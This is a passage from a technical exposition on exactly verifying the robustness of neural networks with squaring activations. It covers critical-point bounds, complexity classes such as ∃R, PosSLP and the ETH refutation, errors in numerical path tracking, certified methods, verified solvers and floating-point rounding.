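The Bézout bound of Berthomieu and colleagues takes these lower degrees into account. With at least one weakly nonlinear input it is

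D(D − 1)^k,

regardless of how many there are. For D = 12, eight inputs and k = 3, the bound is 15,972 instead of about 234 million.

The true count can be lower still. Consider a score difference g(v) + q(u), where v holds the k strongly nonlinear inputs and q is quadratic. The critical equations for the coordinate u1 set every partial derivative except the one for u1 to zero. They determine the other entries of u in terms of u1 and leave at most (D − 1)^k possibilities for v. For each v, setting the score difference to zero then gives a quadratic equation in u1, so there are at most 2(D − 1)^k solutions. For k = 3 and D = 12 this is 2,662, the largest degree among the systems that Berthomieu and colleagues solved in their experiments of this kind. Some of those systems had 50 or more variables.

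This saving depends on the order of the variables. The random change of coordinates adds multiples of earlier partial derivatives to later ones. With the weakly nonlinear inputs first, it adds derivatives only to others of equal or higher degree, so no degree rises. If a strongly nonlinear input came first, its derivative would raise all the others to degree D − 1. Berthomieu and colleagues therefore order the variables by increasing degree of their partial derivatives.

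The k strongly nonlinear directions can be linear combinations of inputs. They can be found by applying the test for effective dimension to only the terms of degree 3 and higher. An orthonormal change of coordinates then separates them from the other directions and maps balls to balls. On a sphere, however, the Lagrange multiplier multiplies every input, so the equations for the weakly nonlinear inputs are linear only when the multiplier is fixed. The number of candidates then grows with the number of these inputs, but only polynomially for fixed k.

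Berthomieu and colleagues also have a bound for variables that fall into groups. If the groups have sizes n1, …, nm and the polynomial has degree di in the i-th group, there are at most

d1^n1 · … · dm^nm · n!/(n1! · … · nm!)

critical points. Consider a score that is linear in eight inputs, with weights that are cubic polynomials in two others. The bound is 3^2 · 45 = 405, compared with 78,732 for a general polynomial of degree 4 in ten variables. With two groups of five inputs and degree 2 in each, however, the formula gives 258,048, which is worse than the general bound. Grouping helps mainly when the polynomial is linear in a large group.

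If the groups do not interact, B is a sum of polynomials, one in each group's inputs. Its maximum on a box is then the sum of their maxima, so each group can be solved as a separate, smaller problem. This does not work on a ball, because the radius constrains all the groups together.

### Weights that only nearly have the structure

Trained weights rarely have any of these properties exactly. A proof about a nearby network that does have them applies to the trained network only with an error bound, as with dropped eigenvalues.

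The earlier bound for a quadratic score difference on a ball also holds on other regions, with the largest distance from the centre in place of the radius. On the box from −1 to 1 with 784 inputs, the square of this distance is 784, so dropping an eigenvalue of only 0.01 can change the score difference by up to 7.84. Soltanalian and Mousavi show that the original form's value at the maximiser of the simplified form is below the true maximum by at most twice such a bound. The factor is 2 because the error can occur at both this maximiser and the true one, and it drops to 1 if the dropped eigenvalues all have the same sign.

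In a deeper network, let W be the first weight matrix and write an input in the ball as ξ + u. Keep Wξ exactly and drop the small singular values of W only where it multiplies u. If σ is the largest dropped singular value, the sums that enter the first activations change by at most σρ. Let G be an upper bound on the length of the gradient of the remaining layers, over all the values these sums can take in the ball. The score difference then changes by at most

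Gσρ.

The original network keeps its class if the simplified score difference stays below −Gσρ. Both networks agree at ξ, so this test cannot succeed if Gσρ is at least |B(ξ)|. Depth makes failure more likely because each squaring roughly doubles a small relative error, which therefore grows by a factor of about 2^s after s squared layers. Cancellation between terms can increase it further.

The three-input example shows how the error bound can exceed the margin. Suppose we add a third hidden unit, (1 − εz3)^2, to the score of class c and lower that class's output bias by 1. The first layer now has rank 3 unless ε = 0. On the cube, |z3| is at most 2/5, so together these changes alter B by at most 0.8ε + 0.16ε^2. For ε = 0.1 this is 0.0816, well below the margin of 0.32, so the two-variable calculation still proves the claim. For ε = 0.4 it is 0.3456, so the proof fails even though the claim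 is still true. It fails because the bound combines the worst value of B with the worst value of the error, which occur at different inputs here.

For an almost symmetric network, one can average the coefficients of B over all permutations of the inputs and bound the remainder. This works if the weights differ only by small training noise. In an image classifier, the weights depend strongly on position, so the remainder is typically about as large as B itself.

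It is safer to build the structure into the network. A linear layer with r outputs before the first activation guarantees rank r, and shared weights guarantee symmetry. As with the parameter discriminant, one can also round a trained network to the desired structure and deploy the rounded network, which removes the need for an error bound. The two factors of a low-rank matrix should then be stored separately, because rounding their product would usually restore full rank.

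## Worst-case cost: inputs, depth and coefficient size

For a network without special structure, the time needed to compute an exact answer depends on the number of inputs n, the composite degree D and the bit length τ of the longest coefficient. With a fixed number of variables, both cylindrical algebraic decomposition and critical-point methods run in time polynomial in D, τ and the number of polynomials. For two inputs, the main term in the bound of Berthomieu and colleagues is about 4D^9(τ + D), ignoring constants and logarithms. With 100-bit coefficients, this is about 10^8 bit operations for two squared layers and more than 5 × 10^30 for ten. If the number of variables can grow, every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

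### Which networks are hard to verify

*The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a catalogue of problems, includes neural network reachability, the problem of deciding whether some input in a given polytope produces an output in another given polytope. Searching for a counterexample to a robustness claim on a box is a problem of this kind.

The problem's difficulty depends on the activation function. Without one, the problem takes polynomial time, as Bollig notes. For ReLU networks it is NP-complete, and *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) shows that it stays in NP for every piecewise linear activation. NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. Here the proof lists which linear piece each unit uses at some counterexample, and linear programming checks whether a counterexample using those pieces exists.

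The problem for one squared layer on a box is also NP-complete. It is NP-hard by reduction from the partition problem. It is in NP because the quadratic score difference reaches its maximum on some face of the box, where the critical equations are linear. Some maximiser therefore has rational coordinates whose length is polynomial in the input size.

With two squared layers, this argument fails. For example, the score difference (x1x2 − 1)^2 + (x1 + x2 − 3)^2 is zero only when x1 and x2 are (3 + √5)/2 and (3 − √5)/2, in either order. Solutions can also be very large. If y0 = 2, y1 = y0^2, …, y20 = y19^2, then y20 has 315,653 digits.

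The class ∃R consists of all problems that can be translated in polynomial time into the existential theory of the reals. Verification with two squared layers is as hard as any problem in this class. A proof can start from a restricted form of the existential theory of the reals, in which all variables lie between 1/2 and 2 and all equations have the form x = 1, x + y = z or xy = 1. *∃ℝ ⊂ CH* (Meiburg, 2026) also uses this form. Two squared layers can compute the sum of the squared differences between the two sides of each equation, because the first layer can supply the products and the second the squares. If this sum is the score difference B, then B is positive on the whole box exactly when the equations have no solution there.

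The same works for a ball. The equations 2x − 1 = 2u^2 and 2 − x = v^2, with new variables u and v, can replace the bounds on each x. Every solution then has coordinates of absolute value at most 2, so all solutions lie in a ball around the origin.

| Network | Region | Finding a counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| No activation | polytope | polynomial time |
| ReLU | polytope | NP-complete |
| One squared layer | ball | polynomial time |
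| One squared layer | box | NP-complete |
| Two or more squared layers | ball or box | ∃R-complete |

The step from NP to ∃R is due to exact ties, where B = 0. Suppose the number of layers is fixed and the task is only to distinguish networks with B ≤ 0 somewhere in the ball from those with B ≥ ε everywhere in it, where ε is a fraction of moderate length. This problem is in NP, because rounding the coordinates of a counterexample to short fractions gives a point where B is still below ε.

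Uncertain weights make the problem harder even for linear networks, which have no activation function. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that deciding whether a fault is possible in such a network is ∃R-hard when its weights are known only to within a tolerance. An unknown weight multiplies an unknown value, so the output is a polynomial in the unknowns. Tightening the tolerance does not remove the hardness. The complexity with only one uncertain weight is an open question.

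### The counting hierarchy

Until 2026, the best general bounds placed ∃R between NP and PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. In June, *Intractability of Hilbert's Nullstellensatz implies algebraic hardness of permanent* (2026) still listed as open whether ∃R lies in the counting hierarchy, a class inside PSPACE. ChatGPT proved that it does, in a manuscript that Alex Meiburg completed with it on 29 September. On 6 October, OpenAI released its own proof, which the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists among results by an unreleased internal model.

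The counting hierarchy, CH, is built from majority questions, such as whether a network assigns class c to more than half of the 2^n inputs whose entries are all 0 or 1. The complexity class PP consists of problems of this type, which reduce to deciding whether a polynomial-time program answers "yes" for more than half of all strings of a given length. C_0P denotes the problems solvable in polynomial time, and C_1P denotes PP. Each further level consists of majority questions about programs that may also use a subroutine that instantly solves any problem from the level below. CH is the union of all levels.

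Meiburg's manuscript begins by turning the equations into a polynomial F of degree 4 that is never negative, tends to infinity in every direction and has a real zero exactly if the equations have a solution. If there is no zero, F stays above a tiny positive number with a known bound. Adding a very small multiple of x1^6 + … + xn^6 gives critical equations of the form

xi^5 = gi(x), where each gi has degree at most 3.

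These equations have 5^n complex solutions, counted with multiplicity. The original equations have a real solution if and only if F is below the known bound at at least one real critical point.

Next, the proof takes a linear function with a different value at every critical point. These values are the roots of one polynomial of degree 5^n. This polynomial is too large to write down for large n, but the proof only needs individual binary digits of its coefficients. The sums of powers of the roots determine these coefficients, and a formula from residue theory expresses each sum as one coefficient of another polynomial, which a short program computes.

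CH can handle such exponentially long calculations if they need only a fixed number of stages. *Some algebraic and geometric computations in CH via Chow forms* (2026) restates the general theorem for exponentially large circuits of threshold gates. A threshold gate tests whether enough of its inputs are 1. This is a majority question, so each layer of gates uses one level of the hierarchy. Adding, multiplying and dividing long integers takes only a few layers.

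The last step detects real critical points. It uses a polynomial that is negative at the real critical points satisfying certain conditions and positive at the other real critical points, and multiplies the polynomial's values over all critical points, real and non-real. The non-real points come in conjugate pairs, each of which contributes a positive factor, so the product is negative exactly when an odd number of real points satisfy the conditions.

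The parity alone is not enough to determine whether B is negative at any real critical point. On the unit circle around (−2, 0), the running example has two real critical points, and B is negative at both. The product of B over all four complex critical points is therefore positive, as it would be if B were negative at neither. An extra condition on the sign of the derivative of w(t), the polynomial from the earlier calculation, separates the two points, because the derivative is positive at t = 1 and negative at the other real root. In general, one can choose each such condition so that at most half of the remaining points satisfy it. A list of conditions whose length is proportional to n therefore isolates a single point, and guessing this list adds one more level.

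OpenAI's proof puts ∃R in C_26P, and a refined version of the argument lowers this to the fourth level, C_4P. It uses one level for a product over all critical points that gives each real critical point a short label, a second for the product that tests the labels, a third for the sign of the resulting number, and a fourth for random choices. Meiburg's manuscript also puts sentences with a fixed number w of alternating quantifier blocks in level 9w + 17.

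The theorem gives evidence that ∃R is easier than PSPACE, because if the two were equal, PSPACE would collapse to the fourth level of the counting hierarchy. It does not give a faster algorithm. PP contains NP, and nobody knows how to solve PP's hardest problems in less than exponential time. Carrying out the proof directly would mean summing over all 5^n critical points. For ten variables that is 9,765,625, compared with at most 118,097 candidates in the earlier calculation for a polynomial of degree 4 on a ball.

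### Lower bounds after the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Until October 2026, the usual argument that verification needs exponential time relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. ETH concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has at most three variables, such as "a or b or not c". Under ETH, there is a fixed c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time at least 2^(cn).

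The hypothesis also gives a lower bound for networks. With 1 for true and −1 for false, the clause above becomes (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 + c) = 0. Let B be the sum of the squares of the products for all clauses and of the expressions xi^2 − 1. Three squared layers can compute B, and B is zero at some input exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause. The network has one input for each variable, so ETH implies that verification takes time exponential in the number of inputs.

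On 26 October, OpenAI announced an AI-generated disproof of ETH. The algorithm counts the satisfying assignments in time

2^(O(n log log n/√log n)),

apart from a polynomial factor. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. The machine-checked proof in Lean covers a weaker bound with (log log n)^2 in place of log log n, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, and this also refutes ETH. Anthropic published a second disproof shortly afterwards.

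The algorithm has no practical use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, computed from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that the faster of its two algorithms is an exhaustive search whenever there are fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, extracted the constants from the proof and found that, for a bounded number of clauses per variable, the guaranteed running time exceeds 2^n unless there are more than 2^(10^9) variables and clauses. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) finds that algorithms of Anthropic's type give no speedup for general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables.

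Experts have since supported the result. Szeider checked the Lean statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended theorem, with the weaker bound. Lance Fortnow had not verified the proof but wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that it was safe to assume ETH was false. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the computer scientist Ryan Williams to lead efforts to understand and check the proof, and that Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. Impagliazzo called the first version completely unreadable. The group plans a fully readable proof, an online review by the end of 2026 and a meeting in 2027. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page elementary disproof in November.

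A slightly weaker lower bound can replace the old one. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990 is equivalent to the claim that, for every ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)). The new algorithms do not contradict this. By the same translation to networks, the hypothesis rules out verification in time 2^(n^0.99) times a polynomial in the size of the network.

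Fortnow also points out that the new algorithm does not speed up NP problems in general, because translating them into 3-SAT can add too many variables. One of his examples is Subset Sum, which includes the partition problem used to prove hardness for boxes. OpenAI's collection has a separate algorithm for Subset Sum that runs in O(2^(0.49n)) time, which is still exponential.

Listing all decision regions takes exponential time in the worst case, and this does not depend on any unproven complexity hypothesis. The earlier score difference (x1^2 − 1)^2 + … + (xn^2 − 1)^2 − 1/2 has degree 4 and 2^n negative regions. More generally, if p has degree D/2 and D/2 distinct real roots, then p(x1)^2 + … + p(xn)^2 − c has degree D and, for small enough c > 0, (D/2)^n negative regions. Any algorithm that outputs a point from every region therefore takes at least (D/2)^n steps. This bound does not apply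 to algorithms that only return a single yes-or-no answer.

### The cost of depth

For s layers with squaring activations, D^n equals 2^(sn), so depth and the number of inputs have similar effects on the number of critical points. Adding a layer multiplies the count by roughly 2^n, and adding an input multiplies it by roughly 2^s. The table shows the maximum number of critical points of the distance from an input to the decision boundary.

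| Squared layers | Degree | 1 input | 2 inputs | 3 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 52 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 31,776 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 1,072,694,272 |

All these points can be real. An example is a network with one input in which every layer has one unit that maps x to 2x^2 − 1. If x = cos θ, then 2x^2 − 1 = cos 2θ, so s layers compute cos(2^s·θ). Ten layers therefore give a decision boundary of 1,024 points between −1 and 1, and the predicted class changes at each.

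Sturm's method can handle a one-variable polynomial of degree 1,024, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of layers. Perrucci and Sabia proved in 2005 that deciding whether a one-variable polynomial has a real root is NP-hard if a short program specifies the polynomial. *On the Hardness of PosSLP* (2023) defines such a program as a list that starts with 1 and x, where each later entry is the sum, difference or product of two earlier ones. A deep polynomial network with one input is such a program.

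The cosine example leads to a proof that deep networks are hard to verify in the worst case, even with a single input. Let T_m be the polynomial with T_m(cos θ) = cos(mθ). Short programs can compute T_m even for very large m, using rules such as T_(2m) = 2T_m^2 − 1. Given a 3-SAT problem, assign a different odd prime p_i to each variable, and let M be the product of these primes. For real x, T_M(x) = 1 exactly if x = cos(2πk/M) for some whole number k. Let each such point represent the assignment in which variable i is true exactly if p_i divides k. Every assignment occurs for some k, by the Chinese remainder theorem. If variable i is true, T_(M/p_i) equals 1 at the point, and otherwise it takes one of (p_i − 1)/2 other known values. Each clause can therefore be written as a polynomial equation in x, and adding up squares gives one polynomial that has a real root exactly if some assignment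 satisfies all the clauses.

### The sign at a single input

In a deep network, even classifying one input exactly can be hard, because squaring an integer doubles its length. With 53-bit integer weights and inputs, exact values grow to about 163,000 bits after ten layers with squaring activations, which ordinary software handles easily. After 30 layers, a single value takes about 21 gigabytes.

PosSLP is the general problem of deciding whether the last number a straight-line program computes is positive. Such a program starts with the number 1 and adds, subtracts or multiplies earlier results. A forward pass through a polynomial network with integer weights is a straight-line program. Conversely, squared layers can run any straight-line program because they can multiply. Finding the predicted class of one input to a deep network is therefore as hard as PosSLP.

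Suppose a program computes two numbers, with a billion digits each, that differ by 1. Their leading digits are the same, so rounded arithmetic cannot determine which is larger. Comparing their remainders after division by a random prime will show, with high probability, that they differ, but not which is larger.

ReLU networks avoid this problem. *On the Computing Power of +, -, and ×* (2014) considers circuits that use addition, subtraction and other continuous semialgebraic functions, under a mild condition on the values they can produce. If all the functions are piecewise linear, finding the sign of the result takes polynomial time. Otherwise, finding the sign is equivalent to PosSLP.

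PosSLP also measures the difficulty of numerical computation in general. *PosSLP and Sum of Squares* (2024) connects it with computing a straight-line program's result to a given number of correct digits. *Subtraction makes computing integers faster* (2012) explains its role for an idealised machine that performs each exact arithmetic operation on real numbers in one step. An ordinary computer with a fast subroutine for PosSLP could solve every problem on bit strings that such a machine solves in polynomial time.

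Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for PosSLP. *On the Hardness of PosSLP* shows that, if a conjecture about factors of polynomials holds, a fast randomised algorithm for PosSLP would yield one for every problem in NP. As an upper bound, Meiburg's manuscript shows that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm with a subroutine for PP can solve PosSLP. This bound is lower in the counting hierarchy than the manuscript's bound for ∃R.

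For most inputs, a program can avoid the worst case by evaluating the network with increasing precision until the error bound on the score difference excludes zero. The program stops early unless the difference is extremely small. If there is an exact tie, the bound never excludes zero, so the program has to continue until the precision is high enough to rule out every nonzero value the difference could take.

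### Keeping hidden units as variables

One can treat each hidden unit of a deep network as a variable with its own equation, such as h1 = (x1 + 2x2)^2, instead of expanding the network into one polynomial. All the equations then have degree 2, and their total length is proportional to the number of weights. Verification therefore stays in ∃R at any depth, even though the expanded polynomial can be exponentially long.

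The new variables raise the general bounds but do not change the number of critical points, because each input determines the values of all hidden units. The table compares three choices for a network with two inputs and ten squared layers of two units each: keeping no hidden units as variables, only the two in the fifth layer, or all 20. For each choice, it lists the bound from Nie and Ranestad's formula for the nearest-boundary-point search and the estimated length of the coefficients for 53-bit weights.

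| Hidden units kept | Variables | Highest degree | Bound on critical points | Coefficient length (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 108,000 |
| fifth layer | 4 | 32 | 3,080,192 | 3,300 |
| all | 22 | 2 | 22,020,096 | 106 |

Keeping two units in the middle triples the bound but makes the coefficients about 33 times shorter. The tradeoff is much worse for wide layers. With 100 units in each layer, keeping them all gives 1,002 variables, far too many for cylindrical algebraic decomposition, whose running time is doubly exponential in the number of variables.

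When a network has many inputs, keeping a few hidden values as variables can reduce the worst-case bound, as it did for networks whose inputs enter through a few quadratic forms. The narrowest layers are therefore the best places to introduce variables.

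## What makes an answer exact

Researchers call several quite different kinds of program exact or complete. Suppose a program of each kind answers "yes" when asked whether a network gives every input in a ball the same class. The table lists what could still be wrong with that answer even if the program has no bugs.

| Kind of program | What could still be false after a "yes" |
|---|---|
| Deterministic symbolic algorithm | nothing about the polynomial |
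| Randomised symbolic algorithm | the algorithm missed a region, with a small known probability |
| Path tracking with certified steps | a solution exists that no path reached |
| Path tracking without certified steps | in addition, a path jumped, or the program discarded a real solution |
| Decision up to a tolerance δ | nothing about the polynomial, but a "no" may be wrong |

### Random choices and tolerances

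Deterministic symbolic algorithms, such as cylindrical algebraic decomposition (CAD), compute with exact numbers throughout. Randomised symbolic algorithms do too, but they start with a random change of coordinates, and a few choices can prevent a correct result. The algorithm of Berthomieu and colleagues for sampling every decision region therefore takes an error probability ε as input. It either reports failure or returns a list of points, and with probability at least 1 − ε it returns a list with at least one point in every region.

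A counterexample on the list is genuine whatever the random numbers were, so only a "yes" can be wrong. Making ε small takes little computation. The random numbers come from a range whose size is proportional to 1/ε, so reducing ε from one in a million to one in a trillion makes each number about 20 bits longer. However, ε does not include the chance that the assumption of a smooth boundary is false. The proof also assumes a particular equation solver, but the published program uses a library called msolve, so the proven probability may not apply to it.

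The solver dReal, which Sicun Gao and colleagues developed, decides formulas up to a tolerance δ that the user chooses. It cuts a bounded region into boxes and discards those that cannot contain a solution, using interval arithmetic, which computes a range that is certain to contain the true value. If dReal returns "unsatisfiable", the formula has no solution. If it returns "δ-satisfiable", the formula has a solution once every inequality is relaxed by δ. When the formula describes a counterexample to a robustness claim, "unsatisfiable" therefore proves the claim, but "δ-satisfiable" does not disprove it, because the counterexample may satisfy only the relaxed formula.

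For example, the largest value of B on the disc of radius 6/5 around (−2, 0) is about −0.22, so the network keeps class c' there. With δ = 0.01, the relaxed formula still has no solution, so dReal must confirm the claim. With δ = 0.1, the relaxed disc has radius √1.54 ≈ 1.241. This exceeds the robustness radius of 1.2265, so dReal may report a counterexample to a true claim. The effect of δ also depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying B by 1,000 does not change any prediction, but it makes the same δ 1,000 times stricter for B.

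### How path tracking can go wrong

Alexandr and colleagues call their method exact robustness certification. It relies on homotopy continuation. In theory, the solution paths reach every isolated solution, but the program follows them in floating-point steps, and a step can land on the wrong path.

Suppose two paths currently pass through 0.01 and −0.01, the roots of x^2 = 0.0001, and the prediction for the first path is −0.002. Newton's method then moves to −0.026, −0.0149 and −0.0108 and converges to −0.01, which is on the second path. The equation holds there to full precision, so checking the size of the remaining error would not detect the jump.

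In the running example, a jump could make the program miss the nearest boundary point, (−0.832, −0.374). The smallest remaining distance would be 1.2649 instead of 1.2265, and the program would wrongly certify the disc of radius 5/4, even though the network changes its class inside it. If two paths end at the same simple solution, a jump has occurred. But two paths should end at (−4/5, 2/5), because it is a double root, so the program has to know the multiplicity of a shared endpoint before it can tell whether a jump has occurred.

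Jumps are most likely where solutions lie close together. For the input (−2 + η, 0), with η small, the two solutions near (−4/5, 2/5) are about 1.03√|η| apart, so they are only about a thousandth apart when |η| is a millionth. They are real if η is negative and non-real if it is positive. Alexandr and colleagues treat an endpoint as real if its imaginary part is below a fixed threshold. For η = 10^−12 the imaginary part has length 5 × 10^−7, so both points would wrongly count as real under a threshold of 10^−6. This error can only make the reported radius too small. A threshold that is too strict is more dangerous, because it can discard a real solution whose computed value has a small imaginary part from rounding.

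However, a root of multiplicity exactly two is never the nearest boundary point. Along some curve in the boundary, the distance near such a point behaves like a constant plus t^3, so it decreases on one side of the point. Confusing the two solutions near (−4/5, 2/5) therefore doesn't change the radius, but losing the path to (−0.832, −0.374) does.

Stopping rules are another source of error. Alexandr and colleagues search for the critical points of attention layers with a loop method called monodromy, and stop when further loops find nothing new. This rule works well if the loops mix all the solutions. If a loop permuted 1,155 solutions at random and the program had found all but one, the loop would find the last one with probability 1,154/1,155.

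Some loops cannot reach every solution. If the two output biases in the running example are equal, the boundary consists of two lines, and changing only the input keeps the foot of a perpendicular on its own line. A search that starts on the line 4x1 + 3x2 + 1 = 0 would stop after finding one solution and give a radius of 7/5, although the true radius is 3/√5, or about 1.34. Alexandr and colleagues avoid this problem by varying the weights too, and they used the rule only for counting. If a verifier took its starting points from such a search, any solution the search missed would also be missing from every later answer.

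Their benchmark gives some evidence that such errors are rare. The program found a violation in all 80 cases with a planted counterexample, which lay between 98% and 100% of the ball's radius from the centre. If these cases count as independent trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 3.7% at 95% confidence. The benchmark also detects an error only if the program misses every boundary point inside the ball.

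### Certified paths

Interval arithmetic can prove that a computed solution is real and unique. The Krawczyk test, a variant of Newton's method for intervals, takes an interval X with midpoint m and a number Y close to 1/f'(m), and computes

K = m − Y·f(m) + (1 − Y·f'(X))(X − m),

where f'(X) is an interval that contains every value of f' on X. If K lies strictly inside X, then X contains exactly one root of f. For several unknowns, X is a box and Y a matrix.

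For the nearest boundary point in the running example, the multiplier λ is a root of f = 20λ^2 + 4λ − 1. Let X be the interval from 0.144 to 0.146, and let Y = 1/9.8. Then f(0.145) = 0.0005 and f' lies between 9.76 and 9.84 on X, so K lies between 0.14494 and 0.14496. This is inside X, so the test succeeds. The test can also replace the threshold for imaginary parts. If a box of complex points is symmetric under complex conjugation and contains exactly one solution of a real system, that solution equals its own conjugate, so it is real.

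*Certified homotopy tracking using the Krawczyk method* (Duff and Lee, 2024) applies the test to a whole step along a path by treating the path parameter t as an interval too. The box then contains exactly one solution for every t in the step, so the program cannot switch paths unnoticed. An earlier certified method, by Beltrán and Leykin, mostly suited dense polynomials and standard starting systems. Duff and Lee's method also allows a starting system from the same family as the target, such as another network with the same architecture. *A priori bounds for certified Krawczyk homotopy tracking* (Lee, 2025) proved the first bound on the number of steps such a method needs, in terms of a weighted length of the path. Choosing step sizes from bounds computed in advance also reduced the number of iterations.

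A certified path proves that its endpoint is a solution, but it doesn't prove that the paths find every solution. That requires as many distinct certified endpoints as the target system can have solutions. Four would be enough in the running example, but two of the paths end at the double root, where f' is zero. There the interval 1 − Y·f'(X) contains 1, so K is at least as wide as X and the test fails at any precision. *Certified algebraic curve projections by path tracking* (2025) accordingly describes the method for systems with finitely many nonsingular solutions. Paths that diverge to infinity also leave fewer certified endpoints than the proof requires.

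Moving the input slightly avoids the double root. At (−2.001, 0), all four solutions are real and distinct, and the closest two are about 0.033 apart. The distance to the boundary changes by at most the distance the input moves, so certifying the radius at the new point and subtracting 0.001 still proves the claim for the disc of radius 6/5 around (−2, 0).

Certified tracking cannot recover starting points that a monodromy search missed. Nor can it find cusps of the boundary.

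### A region that a numerical package missed

Berthomieu and colleagues give an example in which a numerical program missed a whole region. HypersurfaceRegions, a package written in the Julia language, computes sample points in the regions where a polynomial is nonzero. They ran it on

f = ((x1 − 1)^2 + x2^2 − 1 − 2^(−16)) · ((x1 + 1)^2 + x2^2 − 1 − 2^(−16)).

The zeros of f form two circles of radius just over 1, which overlap in a lens about 0.000015 wide and 0.0078 high. The package finished without an error but returned no point in the lens.

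A network with two squared layers can have f as its score difference. The function f is negative at (1, 0), and on the disc of radius 1 around this point it is positive only in the lens. Someone relying on the package's list of regions would therefore conclude that the class never changes on the disc. The origin, where f = 2^(−32), is a counterexample.

The package has a safeguard that stops it with an error when critical points are nearly singular. Berthomieu and colleagues tested 13 polynomials from applications, and the safeguard stopped the package on five, all of them close to singular. It did not trigger in the example of the two circles.

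This polynomial is also difficult for the symbolic algorithm, whose guarantee does not apply because the circles cross and the boundary is not smooth there. Berthomieu and colleagues handled their singular test polynomials by subtracting 2^(−32), but doing so here would make the lens disappear, because f never exceeds 2^(−32) inside it. A smaller constant would be necessary.

### Evidence that others can check

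Anyone can check a counterexample without trusting the program that found it. For the disc of radius 5/4 around (−2, 0), one counterexample is (−41/50, −19/50). A few multiplications confirm that its squared distance from the centre is 1.5368, which is less than the squared radius of 1.5625, and that B is 0.1108 there.

A proof that no counterexample exists must account for every point of the disc. For one squared layer on a ball, the S-lemma gives a short proof. For deeper networks, the evidence is usually a record of the algorithm's steps. Kremer (2022), in *Formal proofs for Cylindrical Algebraic Coverings*, notes that for several simpler methods in arithmetic solvers, the intermediate facts may be hard to find but are easy to prove. CAD is harder to check because one must also confirm that each sample point represents its whole cell, which requires the theory of discriminants and resultants.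 A covering needs fewer cells but relies on the same theory.

Claims about equations often have simpler certificates. For example, the identity

1 = B − ½(x1 + 2/5)·∂B/∂x1 − ½(x2 − 1/5)·∂B/∂x2

proves that the decision boundary of the running example is smooth. If B and both derivatives were zero at some point, real or complex, the identity would give 1 = 0. *Automated Tactics for Polynomial Reasoning in Lean 4* (2026) automates this kind of proof. An outside algebra system finds the certificate, and the proof checker Lean verifies it. Such certificates concern equations, so robustness claims, which involve inequalities, need additional arguments.

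### Verified procedures

One can prove once that the algorithm is correct instead of checking each answer. This is worthwhile because solvers contain errors. In *Verified Quadratic Virtual Substitution for Real Arithmetic*, Scharager, Cordwell and colleagues (2021) compared their verified program with Redlog, Z3, Wolfram Engine and SMT-RAT on 378 benchmark problems and found inconsistencies in some of the tools.

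Scharager and colleagues proved their program correct in Isabelle, another proof checker. The program eliminates a variable by substituting finitely many expressions for it, such as the roots from the quadratic formula, so the degree in that variable must be low. Even in the disc claim, eliminating x2 can leave a polynomial of degree 4 in x1. *A First Complete Algorithm for Real Quantifier Elimination in Isabelle/HOL* (2023) removes this restriction by combining Tarski's method with a later one by Ben-Or, Kozen and Reif.

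In 2012, *Formal proofs in real algebraic geometry* verified a complete but impractically slow algorithm in Coq (now called Rocq). Mahboubi (2013) reported that Coq still had no CAD program that was both efficient and proved correct. A library by Cohen, Djalal and Vermande now contains a formal proof of Collins's method, and Vermande presented *Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition in Coq/Rocq* in January 2026.

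Speed is still a weakness, because verified programs often lack the optimisations that make ordinary solvers usable. In *A Proof-Producing Decision Procedure for Real Arithmetic*, McLaughlin and Harrison took a different approach, writing a program that constructs a formal proof of every answer in the proof checker HOL Light. They call it the first generally useful program of its kind but say that many problems are intractable.

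Lean has caught up, at least in theory. In June 2025, *Real Closed Fields Project* (Khovanov, 2025) described the Tarski–Seidenberg theorem as a distant goal. By December, Khovanov had proved the standard characterisations of real closed fields. By late November 2026, lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* listed quantifier elimination for the reals as solved by an AI system, Axiom Prover.

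The lean-eval problem *Quantifier elimination for the theory of real closed fields* requires a function that turns every formula into an equivalent one without quantifiers. The function may use the axiom of choice to pick its output, once a proof shows that a suitable formula exists. A solution therefore proves Tarski's theorem but need not contain a program that can run on a network. *Formalizing Wu-Ritt Method in Lean 4* (2026) similarly verifies a method for solving polynomial equations and leaves executable code for future work.

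### From real numbers to floating point

Even a verified answer is about the polynomial over the real numbers, while the deployed network rounds after almost every operation. Barring overflow and underflow, each rounding multiplies a result by 1 + e, where |e| is at most the unit roundoff u. The value of u is 2^(−53) in double precision, 2^(−24) in single precision and 2^(−11) in half precision. If E bounds the total rounding error in the two scores, then proving B < −E on a region guarantees that the deployed network keeps class c' there. The condition that B < −E throughout the region is again a first-order sentence with the same number of variables.

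In the running example, computing both scores takes ten operations that may round. On the disc of radius 6/5 around (−2, 0), following the errors through these operations gives an error bound of about 2,516u, and the exact margin is 0.22.

| Arithmetic | Bound E on the rounding error | Does the proof carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Double precision | 3 × 10^−13 | yes |
| Single precision | 0.00015 | yes |
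| Half precision | 1.23 | no |
| bfloat16 (u = 2^(−8)) | about 10 | no |

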